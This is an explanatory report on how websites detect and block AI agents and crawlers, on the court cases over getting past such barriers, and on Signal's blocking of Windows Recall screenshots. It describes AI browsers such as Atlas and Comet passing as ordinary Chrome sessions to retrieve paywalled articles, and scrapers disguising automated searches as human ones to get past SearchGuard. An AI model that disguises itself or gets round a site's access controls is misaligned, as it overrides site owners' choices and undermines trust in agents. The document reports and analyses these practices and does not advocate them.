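None of these requests came from the companies named. The researchers then asked Anthropic's real fetcher to collect 180 of the pages that had refused their imitation of it. It received 77 percent of them. It declined to collect another 14 percent because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and sites blocked only 2 percent. Most of the sites were therefore refusing requests that claimed to be from Claude without proof, and would admit the real fetcher. The researchers ran this check only on Anthropic's fetcher, so it is weak evidence of how sites treat the others.

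A site's robots.txt file is a poor guide to which fetchers its server refuses. In 88 percent of cases where a site refused one of the on-demand fetchers, its robots.txt file did not bar that fetcher. Of the sites whose files did bar a fetcher, 62 percent sent it the page anyway, leaving compliance up to the fetcher.

Less popular sites refused agents less often. Among sites ranked between 10,000 and one million, about a fifth still refused training crawlers, but only 8 to 11 percent refused the on-demand fetchers.

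Access varies more among merchants' sites. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 555 merchants' home pages using two programs that openly identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the page at 18.9 percent of the sites. The share was 8 percent for sports and venue sites, 29 percent for retailers and 43 percent for travel companies, although the sample included only 35 travel companies. At 63 sites the server refused even the request for robots.txt, the file that sets out a site's rules for crawlers. The researchers work for a company with a commercial interest in assessing merchants.

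The study also examined four large merchants in more detail. Three blocked both programs that declared themselves from the pages showing what was for sale. An AI assistant then opened all three sites in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step. This doesn't show that the declaration caused the blocking, because the two kinds of visit differed in other ways.

### How a visitor behaves

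A site can also ignore the name and look for signs of automation. A script on the page records details of the browser, such as screen size and installed fonts, and how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

Detecting AI agents works very well in the laboratory. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven browsing agents, including OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, book a flight, shop and post on a forum on a test website, 1,000 times each. Fifty-six students did the same tasks. The researchers measured their detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The detector scored 0.999 using only behaviour, but about 0.8 using only browser details, because several agents ran in the same ordinary browser.

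The score for behaviour fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 when the detector met a task it had not been trained on. Adding the browser details brought it back above 0.93. These scores count mistaking one agent for another, so mistakes between agents and people may have been rarer. In a similar test, again on their own website, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identified six agents, people and older kinds of crawler with 100 percent accuracy in *Whose Agent Are You?*. But after only three requests, their detector's F1 score was just over 0.6.

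Both tests used agents that were not trying to hide. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race as agents come to behave more like people.

For a publisher, the delay matters more than the accuracy. Wang and colleagues' detector needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, but a server normally sends a whole article in its first reply, so an agent has the text before it has scrolled enough to look suspicious. Behavioural detection is better suited to actions later in a visit, such as logging in, buying a ticket or opening a fiftieth article.

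Commercial products did less well. Wang and colleagues put their test site behind Cloudflare's free tools and switched on both of its controls for AI visitors. The tools fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the browsers on users' machines kept working. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid detection.

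### CAPTCHAs and silent scores

A CAPTCHA is a test that should be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus. Many sites have moved to scoring visits in the background, partly because puzzles drive customers away. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, gives each visit a score between 0 and 1 and by default treats anything below 0.5 as suspicious.

Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested both visible puzzles and silent scoring in *Broken Gates*. Commercial solving services passed the visible puzzles 100 percent of the time but averaged only 23 percent against reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors silently. Silent scoring is also more common, appearing on 67 percent of the sites where they found one of the four big systems.

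To let ordinary people through without a puzzle, silent scoring has to rely on signs of an ordinary person's browser. An agent working in that browser can show the same signs, and better engineering may not remove this weakness. Puzzles have a similar problem because they test whether a person is present, which is still true when someone is using an AI browser.

### The 9,000-word article

In late October 2025 Aisvarya Chandrasekar and Klaudia Jaźwińska, two researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, asked two AI browsers to retrieve a 9,000-word article that *MIT Technology Review* reserves for subscribers. Both OpenAI's Atlas, released the week before, and Perplexity's Comet returned the full text, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025). When the researchers asked the ordinary ChatGPT and Perplexity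 chatbots for the same article, both replied that they could not open it because the magazine had blocked their companies' crawlers.

The chatbots' crawlers identified themselves by name, so the magazine could block them. Atlas and Comet appeared in its records as normal Chrome sessions, so it could not block them by name, and blocking all Chrome sessions would have shut out a large share of its readers.

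*MIT Technology Review*, *National Geographic* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* used overlay paywalls, which send the full article to the browser and cover it with a box asking the reader to subscribe or log in. An agent that reads the page's text can therefore read the article. If the sites had kept the article on the server, an agent could not have got it just by looking like Chrome.

*The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg use server-side paywalls, which check the reader's account before sending the full text. If an agent's user has no subscription, the page the agent receives does not contain the full text, so the agent cannot uncover it.

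Gadgets 360, a technology site, later could not reproduce the finding, according to NDTV. The Mainstream's *AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity’s Comet reportedly bypass paywalls* mentions a retest with Comet, and MediaPost's *Pushing Past The Paywall*, relying on an Indian newspaper, says the browser was denied access. Perplexity may have changed Comet in the meantime, or the two tests may have differed in some detail. If the magazine was still sending the whole article, the refusal came from Perplexity's software, and the company could reverse it in any update.

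The Tow Center researchers saw similar restraint in Atlas, which, unlike Comet, seemed to avoid the sites of companies that were suing OpenAI. But when they asked Atlas to summarize an article from PCMag, whose owner was suing OpenAI, it drew on social media posts, syndicated copies and other outlets' coverage. Asked about a *New York Times* article, it instead summarized reports from four competing news organisations, three of which had licensing deals with OpenAI.

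### What a login can stop

A server-side paywall is the strongest barrier a publisher can put in front of an agent whose user hasn't paid. To get the article from the publisher, the agent would need somebody's login. The drawback is that search engines can't index text they never receive. If the publisher makes an exception for search crawlers, it must again rely on checking their names and IP addresses.

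Once a subscriber has logged in, an AI browser can read the article on their behalf. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explains that logging in proves control of an account, and a program can use valid credentials as easily as a person can. The text may then go to the company that runs the model. OpenAI told the Columbia researchers that by default it did not train its models on pages people visited in Atlas, but the researchers found it unclear how much the company was learning from articles that subscribers had unlocked.

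Accounts let a publisher act against bulk reading. If one subscriber's account opens 2,000 articles in a day, the publisher can see this and close the account, whatever software is responsible. If a subscriber's agent reads six articles each morning and writes a summary, the publisher would have little chance of noticing, because an interested person might read as many. The publisher can forbid this in its terms, but it would still have to detect it to enforce them.

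### Signatures from agents that want to be known

Lists of IP addresses work for large companies that own their addresses, but not for a small developer whose agent runs on rented computers, or for an agent on its user's laptop. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard at the IETF, would let any operator prove its identity.

An agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a known address on its website. The agent signs part of each request with the secret key, and the site it visits checks the signature against the published key. In the *terms.txt* version, a signature lasts no more than five minutes and includes a number meant to be used once, so an eavesdropper gains little by copying it. Cloudflare already recognises signed agents, and Chen, Chen and Karray say their data support verifiable identity as the remedy.

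A site can identify an agent's operator from a valid signature, but it can infer almost nothing from a missing one, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. An unsigned visit could come from a subscriber on her phone or from an agent whose developer chose not to sign. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern among the agents that don't sign, and note that agents that do can choose which requests to sign.

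A site could refuse every unsigned request, as *terms.txt* proposes for protected pages. This makes sense for a data service that only programs use, but on a page meant for people it would also turn away human readers. The site would have to make every person log in, or make every device prove what software it was running, before a missing signature could indicate an agent.

A valid signature doesn't show what the operator will do with the page, and *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that a simple script could use an authenticated agent's identity. The signature may also not show who is directing the agent. In *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 post on Cloudflare's blog, Lee and Becker note that one platform may run programs for thousands of customers, and propose that each request identify the operator behind it.

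Operators willing to sign their agents' requests also need a reason to do so. The Anthropic results suggest that proving its identity now gets an agent into many sites, but Cloudflare's newer settings could weaken that incentive. Cloudflare (2026) defines an "Agent" as automated activity acting in real time on a person's behalf, including browser agents, and announced that from September 15, 2026 it would block this category by default on pages with adverts, for domains new to its network. Under the same changes, a bot with Cloudflare's "Verified" status no longer gets in automatically. An agent that identifies itself honestly could then lose access to pages that it would have received by passing for its user's browser.

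### Charging for each page

A server can reply to an agent with a price instead of refusing it. The web has long had a code for this reply, 402, meaning "payment required". The agent's operator can pay and ask again, or go elsewhere. In July 2025, Cloudflare opened a marketplace for such payments, called pay per crawl.

Chen, Chen and Karray found that 402 replies, which request payment, made up 3.9 percent of the refusals sent to visitors using AI names. The figure doesn't show whether anyone paid. TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026) reports that Cloudflare is changing to payment based on how often AI services use an article, instead of how often they crawl it. This would also cover answers drawn from stored copies.

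Payment also depends on the other gates. A site can only bill an agent it has recognised, as Wang and colleagues note, and an operator has little reason to pay for a page it can get free by not identifying itself. Wikipedia offered a paid data service for years while AI companies copied its pages without paying and strained its servers. It began to secure licensing agreements only after complaining in public, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?*. Charging works best with companies that care about being caught, or that want something the free page doesn't offer, such as cleaner data.

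### Who else gets turned away

Any detector makes mistakes, and when agents are a small share of visitors, many of those mistakes affect people. Suppose a site has a million visits a day, agents make 2 percent of them, and a detector classifies both agents and people correctly 99 percent of the time. It stops 19,800 agents and 9,800 people, so about a third of those it turns away are human. A site can show a puzzle instead of refusing access, which is kinder to people but, based on Ousat and colleagues' results, less effective against programs.

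People who use assistive software are probably more likely to be mistaken for agents. Wang and colleagues found that agents made no continuous mouse movements, and that some filled in text all at once. A blind person who navigates by keyboard doesn't move a mouse either, and dictation software can enter a whole phrase at once. The human comparison group consisted of undergraduates, who Wang and colleagues acknowledge don't represent the full range of human behaviour. For some disabled people, an AI browser may itself be the assistive software.

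Bot detection can also block academic researchers. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular sites with the kind of automated browsers that academics use to study tracking and security. Between 7 and 15 percent of sites refused the browsers, depending on their set-up, and the researchers attributed the refusal to bot detection at 82 percent of those sites. They also reviewed 81 published studies based on such visits and found that 83 percent didn't mention blocking. Findings about the web may therefore describe only the sites that let researchers in.

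A rule against all automated visitors would also exclude the crawlers that web archives and small search engines rely on. Kang and colleagues' test suggests that a site could turn away AI agents and still admit these crawlers, because their detector distinguished AI agents from older crawlers, including Heritrix, which archives use.

Whether a site refuses an unfamiliar bot depends heavily on the network in front of the site. In Chen, Chen and Karray's measurements, 32 percent of sites behind Akamai refused the invented research bot, compared with 0.9 percent of those behind Cloudflare. Cloudflare might refuse a real new search engine more often than that, since it would request far more pages, and Lee and Becker write that Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. They concede that a system based on identity may reach only those "who can afford to be identifiable".

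The refusals also affect the people who sent the agents. Chen, Chen and Karray had six AI models answer questions from the pages that an agent received and from the pages that a browser received. When a site had refused the agent, the two answers nearly always differed materially. A site that recognises an agent can also show it different content. The researchers found one major news publisher serving AI visitors a page with a bank's sponsored text that neither human readers nor Googlebot received. This was rare, but a user who read only the agent's answer could not tell that it had happened.

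### The companies that run the gates

A few companies make most of these decisions. Cloudflare and Akamai handled traffic for 49 percent of the sites in Chen, Chen and Karray's sample but accounted for 75 percent of the refusals. Gundelach and colleagues traced 40 percent of the address records for the million most popular domains to Cloudflare alone.

This helps small sites. A local newspaper could not build its own bot detector, and Cloudflare now gives even its free customers separate switches for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents. But the same company sells the detection, decides which bots count as honest and runs a marketplace where AI companies pay to get past it. Lee and Becker see "a deterrent with teeth" in the threat of losing trusted status across more than 20 percent of web domains.

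Cloudflare has also aimed that deterrent at the largest search companies. Some crawlers, including Googlebot and Microsoft's BingBot, collect pages for both search and AI training. Cloudflare said its September changes would block these crawlers for customers who had chosen to block training, unless the customer opted out. In July, the software developer Simon Willison, who had long thought Google's combined crawler unfair, wondered whether Cloudflare had enough influence to make Google reconsider (Willison, 2026). If neither company gives way, publishers that block the crawler risk disappearing from Google's search results.

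The defaults matter because many owners never change them. Under the announced settings, an owner who puts a new site behind Cloudflare and adds an advert to a page turns agents away from that page without choosing to.

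## What have courts said when an AI service gets past a barrier?

An American judge has held that ignoring a robots.txt file does not violate section 1201, the US anti-circumvention law. Judges have disagreed about bot detection, a stronger barrier. In July 2026, two trial courts ruled eleven days apart on claims about the same Google system, and one dismissed the claims while the other let most of them proceed. In a case about a shopping agent that ran in its user's own browser, an appeals court found that the agent's maker had probably not broken the federal anti-hacking law.

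Most of these rulings are on defendants' requests to dismiss a case early. At that stage the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The plaintiff still has to prove any claim that survives.

### A sign on the lawn

Ziff Davis owns more than 45 publications and websites, including Mashable, CNET and PCMag. It used their robots.txt files to instruct OpenAI's GPTBot not to collect their pages, and it alleged that GPTBot collected them anyway. It sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and circumvention.

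Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed the circumvention claim on December 15, 2025. He held that robots.txt fails the statute's test for an access control because a crawler can read the page without applying any information or process. It only has to disregard a request, which Stein compared to a "keep off the grass" sign. He also held that disregarding an instruction is not circumvention, as the Canadian copyright lawyer Sookman explains in his account of the ruling. Judge Kaplan had held in the DVD case that even a weak lock counts as an access control, but under Stein's ruling a request alone does not.

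Ziff Davis then proposed a new complaint alleging that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to use robots.txt against GPTBot, and had reconfigured the crawler to bypass the files after employees found that obeying them hindered their work. On December 18, Stein refused to allow the new complaint. He reasoned that even if this were true, a robots.txt file has no effect unless a bot's creator chooses to make the bot obey it.

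The ruling left Ziff Davis free to pursue OpenAI for copying its articles, which is the larger part of the lawsuit. It also applies only to section 1201. Goldman points out in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that courts haven't decided whether ignoring robots.txt matters under trespass or anti-hacking law, though he expects scrapers to cite Stein's comparison there too. In Canada, the publishers suing OpenAI in the *Toronto Star* case have made a similar claim about robots.txt.

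### SearchGuard in California

Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025. When a search comes from a source Google doesn't recognise, SearchGuard sends the browser a short test that requires information about the browser and its user. A person's browser answers without the person noticing. Programs that send searches in bulk typically fail, and Google then refuses their searches.

SerpApi, an Austin, Texas, company with about 42 employees, sells Google's search results to customers that include Nvidia, Uber and Perplexity. Google sued it under section 1201 on December 19, 2025, alleging that it got past SearchGuard hundreds of millions of times a day by making automated searches look like people's. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) compares this with an estimated 13.7 billion Google searches a day, which would put SerpApi's share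 at between 1.5 and 6.5 percent. SerpApi, whose revenue is a few million dollars, calculated that Google's count would bring damages to $7.06 trillion at the minimum of $200 per violation.

Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the whole complaint on July 20, 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Google had described its results as publicly available information that it arranges by relevance, and said that a Knowledge Panel, the information box beside some results, "may contain some copyrighted content". Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that SearchGuard does not control access to a copyrighted work when a results page contains no copyrighted content. She permanently dismissed the part of the case about such pages.

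The remaining panels contain something copyrighted, such as a licensed photograph. A measure counts under section 1201 only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority. Google argued that its licences to show the pictures implied this authority, but its complaint gave no facts about their terms. Gonzalez Rogers allowed Google to try again on this point alone.

She rejected several of SerpApi's other defences. Google could sue even though it did not own the copyrights, because the law lets "any person injured" bring a case. Disguising automated searches as human ones would be circumvention if Google could prove SerpApi had done it. SerpApi could also be liable for providing a circumvention service even if it did not sell one.

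Google refiled its complaint on August 10. It dropped its arguments about Google Shopping and Google Maps (Rijo, 2026, *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*). The new complaint described product pictures, song lyrics and users' posts that appear within ordinary search results (PPC Land, *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open*). It also listed a licence from Reddit, two unnamed business partners and Google's privacy policy as sources of permission.

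On November 9 Gonzalez Rogers found all four insufficient. She called the allegations about one of the unnamed partners "bare and conclusory", although she accepted that an owner can give permission without a written contract. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping is lawful. Gonzalez Rogers gave Google until November 30 to file a third version, or the case would end for good.

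### SearchGuard in New York

Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies in October 2025. Reddit users' posts appear in Google's search results, behind SearchGuard. Reddit alleged that Perplexity used SerpApi's service to collect snippets of those posts from Google and put them in a database it uses to answer questions. On July 31, 2026, a federal judge in New York let most of Reddit's section 1201 claims proceed, according to the law firm Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*.

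SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that anyone can read in a browser. The judge disagreed because SearchGuard treats people and machines differently, and compared it to a facial-recognition lock that opens a home's door for residents but not for other visitors. Under this reasoning, a measure can "control access" by blocking programs even if it admits every person.

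This has to be reconciled with the Lexmark printer case, in which a lock on one route didn't count because another route had no lock. Anyone could use the unlocked route, including the rival that Lexmark wanted to exclude. SearchGuard's open route is for people, and a program can use it only by pretending to be a person. On this reasoning, section 1201 could cover much of the bot detection that websites now use.

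A California court had taken a similar view of CAPTCHAs in 2007, when Ticketmaster sued RMG, a maker of ticket-buying software. It held that a CAPTCHA could qualify as an effective barrier because automated programs could not get through it. The legal publisher Chambers (2026) asks whether courts will still call CAPTCHAs "effective" once AI agents can complete them. Judge Kaplan's ruling on weak locks suggests that courts might.

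The New York judge also said that SerpApi could be liable for supplying a tool, and that Perplexity could be liable for using it, because Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries itself. An AI company that pays someone else to get past a barrier may therefore be liable for circumvention too.

Reddit lost its claim under the separate ban on tools for defeating copy controls. The judge held that SearchGuard controls who can see a page but not what they do with it afterwards. Reddit also lost two claims under state law, for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, because federal copyright law displaces state claims that are really about copying.

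### Why the two rulings differ

The two judges agreed on more than the outcomes suggest.

| Question | *Google v. SerpApi* (California) | *Reddit v. SerpApi* (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company sue over works it doesn't own? | Yes | Yes |
| Is disguising a program as a person circumvention? | Yes, if proved | Yes, if proved |
| What copyrighted material was behind SearchGuard? | At most, some licensed items | Some snippets of users' posts |
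| Did the copyright owners authorise SearchGuard? | Google hasn't shown it | Plausibly |
| Result | Dismissed twice | Mostly goes ahead |

Part of the difference is in what each company wanted to protect. Google's first complaint treated most of its results as other people's public information. Reddit's complaint was about writing by its users and staff, and the judge found that at least some of the snippets were creative enough for copyright. SerpApi had argued that snippets are too short to qualify. The judge replied that the rule against copyright in short phrases covers names, titles and slogans of a few words, while the snippets were several sentences long.

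The courts also reached different conclusions about permission. Most of the posts belong to the people who wrote them, so Reddit had to show that its users had given it authority and that it had passed that authority to Google. It relied on its user agreement and its partnership agreement with Google. The New York judge held that owners need only authorise access controls in general, not SearchGuard in particular. The judge contrasted this with Google's case, where Google had alleged little more in its original complaint than that it had licences.

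But Google's August complaint did describe its Reddit licence, and Gonzalez Rogers still found that it didn't show the owners had authorised SearchGuard. So differences in how well the companies drafted their complaints probably don't fully explain the courts' disagreement. Neither court has to follow the other, and appeals from them would go to different appeals courts.

### Videos that anyone can watch

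According to Chambers, more than twenty lawsuits filed by May 2026 accuse companies of breaching section 1201 by using automated tools to download YouTube videos and other web data. ZwillGen, an American law firm, reports that the defendants include Nvidia, Snap and Meta, all sued by YouTube creators. Many of the complaints concern YouTube's "rolling cipher", a regularly changing code that stands between a visitor's software and the video file.

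Several courts have found such allegations sufficient for a case to continue, including a California court in *Cordova v. Huneault* in January 2026 and a New York court in *Sony Music Entertainment v. Uncharted Labs* that April. Uncharted Labs makes the AI music generator Udio. Neither court decided whether the cipher qualifies, leaving that question for a later stage.

The defendants mainly argue that YouTube shows its videos to everyone and only makes them hard to save. If so, the cipher is a copy control, and an AI company would not have broken any ban by bypassing it with its own software. The creators would have to sue over the copying itself. A California court said in 2017 that the access ban does not cover technology that permits access to a work but restricts copying. The creators reply that one measure can control both access and copying, as the scrambling on DVDs does.

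An appeals court may settle some of this in a case that began before the AI lawsuits. Yout, which makes software that saves YouTube streams as files, asked a court to declare its product lawful after the record industry's trade body sent it a warning letter. In 2022 a Connecticut judge ruled against Yout. The judge found that YouTube had an access control, based partly on its terms of service and the lack of a download button on its pages. Yout and its supporters argue that a missing button isn't a protection measure, and that the ruling would endanger many useful tools. As of May 2026, the appeals court had heard the case but not decided it.

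The legal question is the same whether a company downloads one video or a million. But an agent that plays a video in its user's browser and describes it is in a different position, because it uses what YouTube shows any visitor without downloading a file.

### Payment, deleted posts and public facts

Section 1201 appeals to plaintiffs because they can sue over access without proving that anyone infringed their copyright. Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, note that plaintiffs in AI-training cases often can't plausibly allege copying or economic harm. They argue that claims based only on access are vulnerable, because federal courts hear only cases about concrete injuries, and access to a page alone may not be one. Neither SearchGuard judge dismissed a case on this ground, but both plaintiffs alleged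 more than access. Google complained of the cost of answering billions of automated queries, and Reddit of lost licensing income.

Google licenses Reddit's posts for a reported $60 million a year, and the deal forbids Google to enable third parties to extract and resell them. SerpApi charges roughly $9 to $25 per thousand searches. The New York judge found it plausible that SerpApi's service removed Perplexity's reason to sign its own licence, as other AI companies had done.

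Reddit's argument was about its users as well as its own revenue. The judge accepted that people write more candidly about addiction, fertility or their mental health when they can delete their posts. A scraper that keeps copies can still have those posts after they are deleted. A Reddit spokesperson said that scrapers working without permission were "turning the openness of the Internet against itself", according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

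Critics think that Congress wrote section 1201 for a different problem. SerpApi's lawyers argue that it was meant for encrypted DVDs and software, and they told the court that Google named its system SearchGuard, not "CopyrightGuard". The company called its July victory a win for "all who depend on an open internet" (SerpApi (2026)). SerpApi has an obvious interest in this view of the law, but Goldman, a law professor, also thinks that using section 1201 against scraping goes too far.

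Google is an awkward plaintiff because it built its search engine by copying the web. MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit* quotes SerpApi's claim that Google used "swarms of bots" to do this. In comparing itself to Google, SerpApi leaves out that Google's crawler generally identifies itself. Meredith Rose, a specialist in this law at Public Knowledge, told Ars Technica that Google had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner". To win, Google has to argue that its results are full of other people's copyrighted work, which it also uses in its AI-written answers.

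If section 1201 protected every page of search results, Google could also limit competition by deciding which rivals may collect links and facts that any person can look up. Novaknown reports that Google's own tool for automated searches is closed to new customers and will shut on January 1, 2027, and that Google offers the version that covers the full web only to selected partners.

The critics' objection is strongest for material like that. It is weaker for Reddit, whose complaint concerns things people wrote and sometimes withdrew. But a bot detector can't tell the two kinds of material apart. The scrambling on a DVD covers a film and little else, while SearchGuard controls access to everything on the page. A ruling that protects SearchGuard because some snippets are copyrighted also makes it riskier for a program to collect the facts beside them. The New York judge has not had to decide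 how a court should handle that.

### The same barriers in Europe

In Europe, a defendant would gain little by arguing that YouTube's rolling cipher is only a copy control, because EU law bans getting past copy controls as well as access controls. A European court would still have to decide whether a bot detector in front of mostly public facts protects copyrighted works, and whether the detector is proportionate.

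Ignoring robots.txt is unlikely to count as circumvention in Europe either, but the file may have more legal effect there if it is a valid reservation of rights against text and data mining.

The EU also gives database makers a separate right to stop others from extracting substantial parts of a database, even when its contents are facts. This right comes closer than American law to protecting a page of search results, but only makers based in the EU can claim it. In a 2015 dispute between Ryanair and a price-comparison site, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Database Directive does not stop a website from restricting scraping by contract when neither this right nor copyright protects its database.

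### Who was visiting Amazon?

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user, including inside the user's password-protected Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The judge found that Amazon had not authorised the access and that its customers' permission made no difference.

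Perplexity appealed, and Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined the digital-rights group EFF in a brief supporting it (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as one in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers, Stockopedia reported.

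The Ninth Circuit disagreed and lifted the order on August 4. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court read "access" as entering a computer system, and noted that the law applies to "whoever" does so, which means a person. The judges wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). That left the question of whether the person using the tool was the customer or Perplexity.

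The answer depended on how the assistant works. According to the court's description, reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Because those servers never contact Amazon directly, the court concluded that the customer was the one visiting Amazon, with help from Perplexity.

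The judges contrasted this with an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, whose own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. They also worried that, because the CFAA carries criminal penalties, ordinary users might commit a crime under Amazon's theory by letting an agent shop for them. Courts are supposed to resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

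Amazon also failed to show that it would suffer serious harm without the order. It argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the court found this weak and abstract and was not persuaded by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On September 10 the court refused to reconsider, and the case went back to the trial court, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

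The judges found only that Amazon is unlikely to win this claim on the present evidence. They expressly declined to create a legal regime for AI agents, and Cooley notes that the result could change if a company exercised more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. Courts would presumably treat an agent that reads the page's text in the user's browser like one that takes screenshots, because the user's computer still visits the site. An agent in a browser hosted by the AI company is more exposed to liability. So is an on-demand fetcher such as ChatGPT-User, although in a 2022 case about public LinkedIn profiles the same appeals court doubted that the CFAA covers pages open to everybody.

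AI companies therefore have a legal reason to run agents on their users' computers, which is also where websites have the most trouble recognising them. In the Reddit case, however, Reddit alleged that Perplexity ran the queries itself, which would connect the company more directly to the visit.

Amazon could still bring other claims. The CFAA ruling does not address tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass, and a footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. A contract claim has worked against a scraper before. After the 2022 ruling, a trial judge found that the company collecting LinkedIn's profiles had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the company accepted a $500,000 judgment.

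Section 1201 might also apply if an agent deliberately hid from a site's detection software, as MDY's program for *World of Warcraft* did. But the site would have to show that the software protected copyrighted material, and a shop's prices and stock levels are facts, which copyright doesn't cover.

In comments published with McCarthy's article, Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, since Amazon might sue them if they are the ones who access its site. He recalls that Ticketmaster won against RMG even though, as he understands it, RMG's customers ran the software. Another court might therefore hold an agent's maker responsible once it does enough of the work, but nobody yet knows how much is enough. Goldman dislikes the alternative, in which websites rely more on their terms, because people could face legal trouble for breaking rules they never read. For now, Amazon's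 clearest remedy is to close its customers' accounts, if it is willing to lose their business.

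## Can an app hide its screen from an AI agent?

An app can ask the operating system to leave its window out of screenshots, and Windows and Android normally comply. An agent that works from screenshots, as Perplexity's shopping assistant did on Amazon, then sees an empty window. But the app depends on the operating system to hide the window, and the companies that make operating systems now build AI features into them. The messaging service Signal ran into this problem in 2025.

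### Signal and Windows Recall

Recall is a Windows feature that takes frequent snapshots of the screen, analyses the text and pictures in them, and lets users search for anything they have seen. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for PCs with chips suited to running AI, and quickly withdrew it after a public outcry over security. Microsoft says it made a revised version generally available on April 25, 2025.

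The revised version has more safeguards, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*. Recall is off until the user opts in. The snapshots are encrypted and stay on the PC, and the user has to confirm their identity before searching them. A filter tries to skip snapshots that contain passwords or card numbers. The snapshots can still go back a long way, because by default Recall deletes old ones only when it has used up its share of the disk. On a PC with 256 GB of storage, that share is 25 GB.

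Signal encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. It also lets people send messages that delete themselves, which a Recall snapshot could preserve after deletion. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), published on May 21, Signal complained that Microsoft had given app developers no specific setting for keeping content out of Recall. Users could add Signal to a list of apps for Recall to ignore, but Signal couldn't do this for them. Recall already skipped web browsers' private windows, and Signal argued that private messages deserved at least as much care.

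So Signal turned to an older Windows feature. Since Windows 7, a program has been able to tell Windows to show its window only on the monitor, so software that captures the screen records a blank. Signal switched this on by default for Windows 11. Users who try to take a screenshot of Signal now get a black rectangle, as they would with a film.

Signal called this setting a DRM flag, and Schneier on Security's *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (2025) described it as a "repurposed copyright protection tool". Microsoft has described it inconsistently. Its guide to managing Recall also uses the term "DRM flag", but its technical reference, *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)*, distinguishes the setting from DRM and security features because it can't guarantee protection. A Microsoft blog post, *How do I make it more difficult...* (2013), called it "just an obstacle, not a security measure".

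Microsoft's guidance tells developers who want to keep content out of Recall to use the same flag that Signal used. But the flag blocks every kind of screenshot, including ones the user wants.

### What the black window leaves out

Signal warned that some screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired vision may not work properly with the setting on. It therefore made the setting easy to turn off, though users have to confirm a warning first.

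The setting also protects only the computer it is on, and Signal tells users that other people can still take screenshots on their own devices. If someone on Windows writes to a friend on a Mac, the friend can capture the whole conversation. A friend on Windows 11 will have the protection by default, but can switch it off without the sender's agreement. The default matters because one person's privacy in a conversation depends on everyone else's settings.

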